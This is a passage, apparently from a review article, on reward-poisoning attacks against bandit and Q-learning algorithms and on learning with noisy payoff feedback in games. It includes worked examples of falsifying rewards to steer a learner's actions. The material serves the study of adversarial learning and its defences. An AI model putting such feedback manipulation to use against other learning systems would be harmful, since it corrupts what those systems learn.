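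Huang and Zhu concentrate on attackers with a target policy, as do Zhang and colleagues. In all three papers on attacks against bandits, the attackers have target actions. These attackers' objectives don't include the learner's true reward, so an attack may greatly reduce that reward, leave it unchanged or even increase it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a teacher could use the same method to help a learner find the optimal policy sooner.

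In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose the opponent always defects and a Q-learner starts with estimates of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With a step size of 0.1, the learner cooperates for 11 rounds before its estimate for cooperating falls below 1. A well-meaning falsifier could report a reward just below −17 in the first round, and the learner would defect from the second round onwards. Its actual payoff over those 11 rounds would be 10 higher than with true rewards alone.

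A defence can also protect against the wrong thing if it assumes the attacker only wants to increase the learner's regret. The attacker may instead want to promote a particular action, and *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* leaves open how to defend against that.

Arslantas and co-authors are right that their setting is general-sum. In a game, the payoff table shows how far the two sides' interests conflict. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma add up to 6 if both sides cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so one side can gain more than the other loses. The Q-learner in the 13-round cycle earns an average of 1.15 per round, far below the 3 from mutual cooperation but slightly above the 1 from mutual defection. When interests coincide, as in one of Arslantas and co-authors' three-player experiments, a strategic player can raise everyone's payoff.

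### Inaccurate payoffs that nobody controls

A learner's information can be wrong even when no attacker has falsified it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study zero-sum games in which random errors distort the learner's record of past payoffs. The strategic player neither controls nor sees the errors. Their example is a goalkeeper who learns from penalty kicks and relies partly on inaccurate reports about the kicker, who knows how the goalkeeper learns. Do the errors protect the goalkeeper by making his behaviour harder to exploit?

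The learner belongs to the family that Zhang, Du and Dong studied, which includes exponential weights. Here its running totals include the errors, and it multiplies those totals by a learning rate that shrinks over time.

A player in a zero-sum game can guarantee the value of the game in every round, so Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis measure the surplus, which is everything the player earns beyond that. Over T rounds,

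surplus = learner's regret − T × (value of the game − what the player's average strategy guarantees)

The learner's regret, measured in true payoffs, is therefore the most the player can gain. In matching pennies, the value is 0, and a player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time on average guarantees only −0.2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, this lowers the most the player can gain by 2,000. If the learner's regret is 333, which is Hartline's bound for exponential weights at these stakes, the player loses at least 1,667. To profit, the player has to show heads close to half the time on average, but it can still vary its strategy from round to round.

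The simplest plan is to repeat one strategy that guarantees the value of the game, and earn more than that value while the learner still plays inferior responses. Under the paper's conditions, this surplus never exceeds a constant, however long the game lasts. In matching pennies the surplus is zero, because every response to a fair coin toss does equally well.

An active player can do better in two ways:

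- It can exploit the learner's position. When several responses are equally good against the player's strategy, the errors and the learner's penalty for concentrating on a few actions determine how it mixes them. If some strategy beats that mixture on average, the player can shift slightly towards it, by little enough that the learner's mixture hardly changes. The player needs a good estimate of the average mixture.
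- It can exploit the learner's movement. A kicker can lean left and then right by the same amount. The first kick makes the goalkeeper favour the left, and the second takes advantage of that, while her average stays at a coin toss.

Suppose the learning rate shrinks in proportion to t^(−ρ), where t is the number of rounds so far and ρ is between 0 and 1. Then the surplus from position grows at least in proportion to T^ρ, and the surplus from movement grows at least in proportion to T^(1−ρ). Each result also requires further conditions on the game and the errors. With the common choice of ρ = ½, both rates are √T, the same as without errors.

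However, errors can reduce the surplus. If each round adds a new error to the running totals, the accumulated error grows roughly as √t. When ρ is below ½, the learning rate shrinks too slowly to suppress this error, which pushes the learner towards a single action at a time and makes it less responsive to the player's moves. In matching pennies, the surplus from alternating falls to the order of √T. With ρ = ¼ and a million rounds, it drops from about 31,600 to 1,000, or 0.001 a round, ignoring constant factors.

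Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis contrast their model with reward poisoning, where the strategic party controls the feedback. Their assumption that the accumulated error, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero shows why this control matters so much. Their theorems do not cover the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum, but it can still illustrate the difference between random errors and deliberate falsification. If the opponent always defects, the learner's total for defecting is ahead by 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. Independent random errors with a typical size of 1 would add up to roughly 100 in each total, far too little to reverse the order. An attacker with Δ = 0.6 who lowers the payoff for defecting and raises the payoff for cooperating by that amount in every round would shift the difference by 12,000, enough to put cooperating ahead.
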